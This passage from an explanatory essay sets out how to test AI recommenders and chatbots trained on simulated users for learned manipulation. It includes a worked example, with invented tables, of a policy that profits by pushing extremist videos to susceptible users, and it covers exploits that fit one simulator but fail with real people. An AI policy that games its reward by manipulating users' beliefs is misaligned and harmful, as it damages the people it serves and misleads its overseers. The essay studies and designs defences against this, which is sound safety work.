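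In a test for manipulation, however, the penalty removes the case that the designers need to examine. Two of the five models predict that extremist videos will persuade the moderate and three predict that they won't, but the penalty steers the policy away from those videos, so the question goes untested. It would be more useful to treat the disagreement as a reason to collect human data.

Disagreement between models is also only a proxy for error. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) compared several such proxies with the true errors in a simulated robot task, and disagreement tracked the errors most closely. The researchers could check this because they knew the robot's true motion. No comparable ground truth exists for belief change, and language models that play users tend to share one another's mistakes, so their agreement may be weak evidence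 that they are right.

*DARLR* (2025), which trains recommenders on recorded data, calls uncertainty penalties widely accepted. The version in *ROLeR* (2024) would be especially risky in a manipulation test. It measures uncertainty by a user's average distance from the most similar other users, so the penalty is larger for users who resemble nobody else, and highly susceptible users may be among them.

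Gao and colleagues found that these cautious methods also made recommenders favor popular items and categories. In records from a video platform and a music service, people who got more repetition were generally less likely to come back the next day, even when compared with equally active users. Methods meant to make training safer can thus create a rabbit hole in the plain sense of a narrow feed, though one of popular rather than extreme content. To counter this, Gao and colleagues relaxed the penalty in situations where past recommendations had been varied.

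Capping how far a simulated user's belief can move is the most direct filter, but also the easiest to get wrong. A cap of 20 points per conversation would be too low for the more persuadable people in the experiment with GPT-5, who moved more than twice that far on average. A cap of one point per message would still let a policy move someone 60 points in 60 messages. A cap needs to limit both each step and the total shift over a longer period, with exceptions for ordinary facts like bookings.

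For a test, the safe shifts that Carroll and colleagues propose are better than a cap on belief change, because they still let the simulated user change and keep the suspicious result visible for someone to investigate.

**Rejecting users who don't seem human.** Developers could also train a program to tell real users from simulated ones and discard the simulated users it identifies. With current simulators, hardly any would be left. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, a simple classifier distinguished real from simulated users 91 to 99.6% of the time, depending on the simulator. Seeming human is also weak evidence that a simulated user's beliefs change as a human's would.

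### A test that shows where manipulation starts to pay

None of the studies discussed so far combines these lessons in one test. The design below is an inference from their results, and nobody has tried it as a whole.

The first step is to describe each large shift precisely enough for someone to check it. The details in this table are invented.

| | Too vague | Specific enough to check |
|---|---|---|
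| Size | Becomes an extremist | Agreement that political violence is justified rises from 10 to 70 on a 100-point scale |
| Speed | Quickly | Over six weeks |
| Exposure | After seeing extremist videos | After choosing to watch 150 hours of them |
| Prior state | A moderate | A moderate who has lost a job and already distrusts the news |
| Persistence | Not stated | Half of the change remains after a month without such videos |

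It is easy to overlook how long a belief shift lasts, but this can determine whether pushing the user gains clicks overall. In the example of the moderate who converts after three videos, the policy loses six clicks over the first 30 recommendations by pushing, then gains an extra half click per recommendation. If the user returns to their old views before getting another 12 recommendations, the policy ends up with fewer clicks than if it hadn't pushed.

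The second step is to run the test many times, varying both the share of susceptible users and how easily they change. The next table does this by calculation for the same example, showing how many users must be susceptible before pushing extremist videos benefits the recommender. It covers a policy that pushes them to everyone and one that pushes them only to users flagged by the cue, which correctly flags 80% of susceptible users and wrongly flags 1% of others. Both policies keep pushing for all 100 recommendations.

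| Videos needed to convert | Clicks gained per susceptible user | Share needed if the policy pushes everyone | Share needed if it pushes only flagged users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 29 | 41% | 0.9% |
| 5 | 15 | 57% | 1.6% |
| 7 | 1 | 95% | 20% |
| 8 | −6 | Never pays | Never pays |

A designer who tested only the last row would pass the policy, while one who made every user convert after three videos would fail it. The full table is more useful than either result because it shows which facts about people matter. For a policy with the cue, the difference between converting after three videos and after five matters little, but the difference between five and seven matters a great deal.

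The table also makes a vague worry testable. By the rule of three, if none of about 350 randomly chosen moderates converted after watching three such videos, the true share who convert would probably be below the 0.9% in the first row. Nobody should run that experiment with real extremist content, but researchers could try a milder belief or look for records of people who watched such videos anyway. Longer runs need their own table, since a slow change that doesn't benefit the recommender within 100 recommendations may do so within 1,000.

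### Checking an exploit outside the simulation

If a policy learns to manipulate, the third step is to try it on a second simulator, because what it learned may be specific to the first. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) trained two copies of a customer-service agent, each with a different-sized language model playing the customer. After four passes through the training tasks, each copy did better than the other with the customer it had trained with, by 3.9 points in one case and 8.8 in the other. Part of what each copy learned seems to have been specific to its customer, but the evidence is suggestive at best, since it comes from 34 tasks and one training run per copy.

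A second simulator can't settle the matter, though. Suh and colleagues scored their assistants from 0 to 100 with several simulated users. Training with the role-playing language model raised the assistant's score by 20 points with that simulated user and by 12 points with the one fine-tuned on real people's messages. With real people, the same assistant did no better than an untrained one. The comparison is rough, because the scores came from AI judges and covered more kinds of task than the human study. Still, it suggests that a strategy can work with a second simulator, even one built from human data, but fail with people.

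Designers may also wrongly dismiss an exploit that fails on the second simulator only because that simulator has no susceptible users. They should add some, preferably written by a different team from different evidence, so that the two simulators don't share an invented weakness.

The fourth step is to compare the reaction behind the exploit with human data, checking both how often people react and what makes them react. Huang tried to make simulated users push back more like real ones by giving them examples of real replies. This brought the overall rate of pushback closer to the human rate. But real users react differently when the chatbot challenges them than when it agrees, and the examples didn't reproduce that difference. An instruction to use only what the user seemed to know, and to react to whether the chatbot agreed, brought the difference close to the human one. However, the simulated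 users also began to leave without replying 13.1% of the time, up from 3.5%. Designers should repeat the comparison after each change, because fixing one fault can cause another.

A study of a few hundred people may be enough to detect common reactions. If the 283 people in Suh and colleagues' study were a random sample, they would include five or six from a susceptible group that makes up 2% of the population. If the group made up 0.1%, there would be a 75% chance that the study included none of its members. Companies with millions of users could look for rarer reactions in their own records, for instance by checking whether people who got a certain kind of reply later wrote as if they believed the reply.

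If evidence contradicts a simulated reaction, as it probably would for the user who believes anything after enough repetition, the designers should remove the reaction and retrain the policy, because the policy may find another fault. They should keep a reaction that merely lacks evidence. They can then report the exploit as unresolved and state how common the reaction would have to be for the policy to gain from it.
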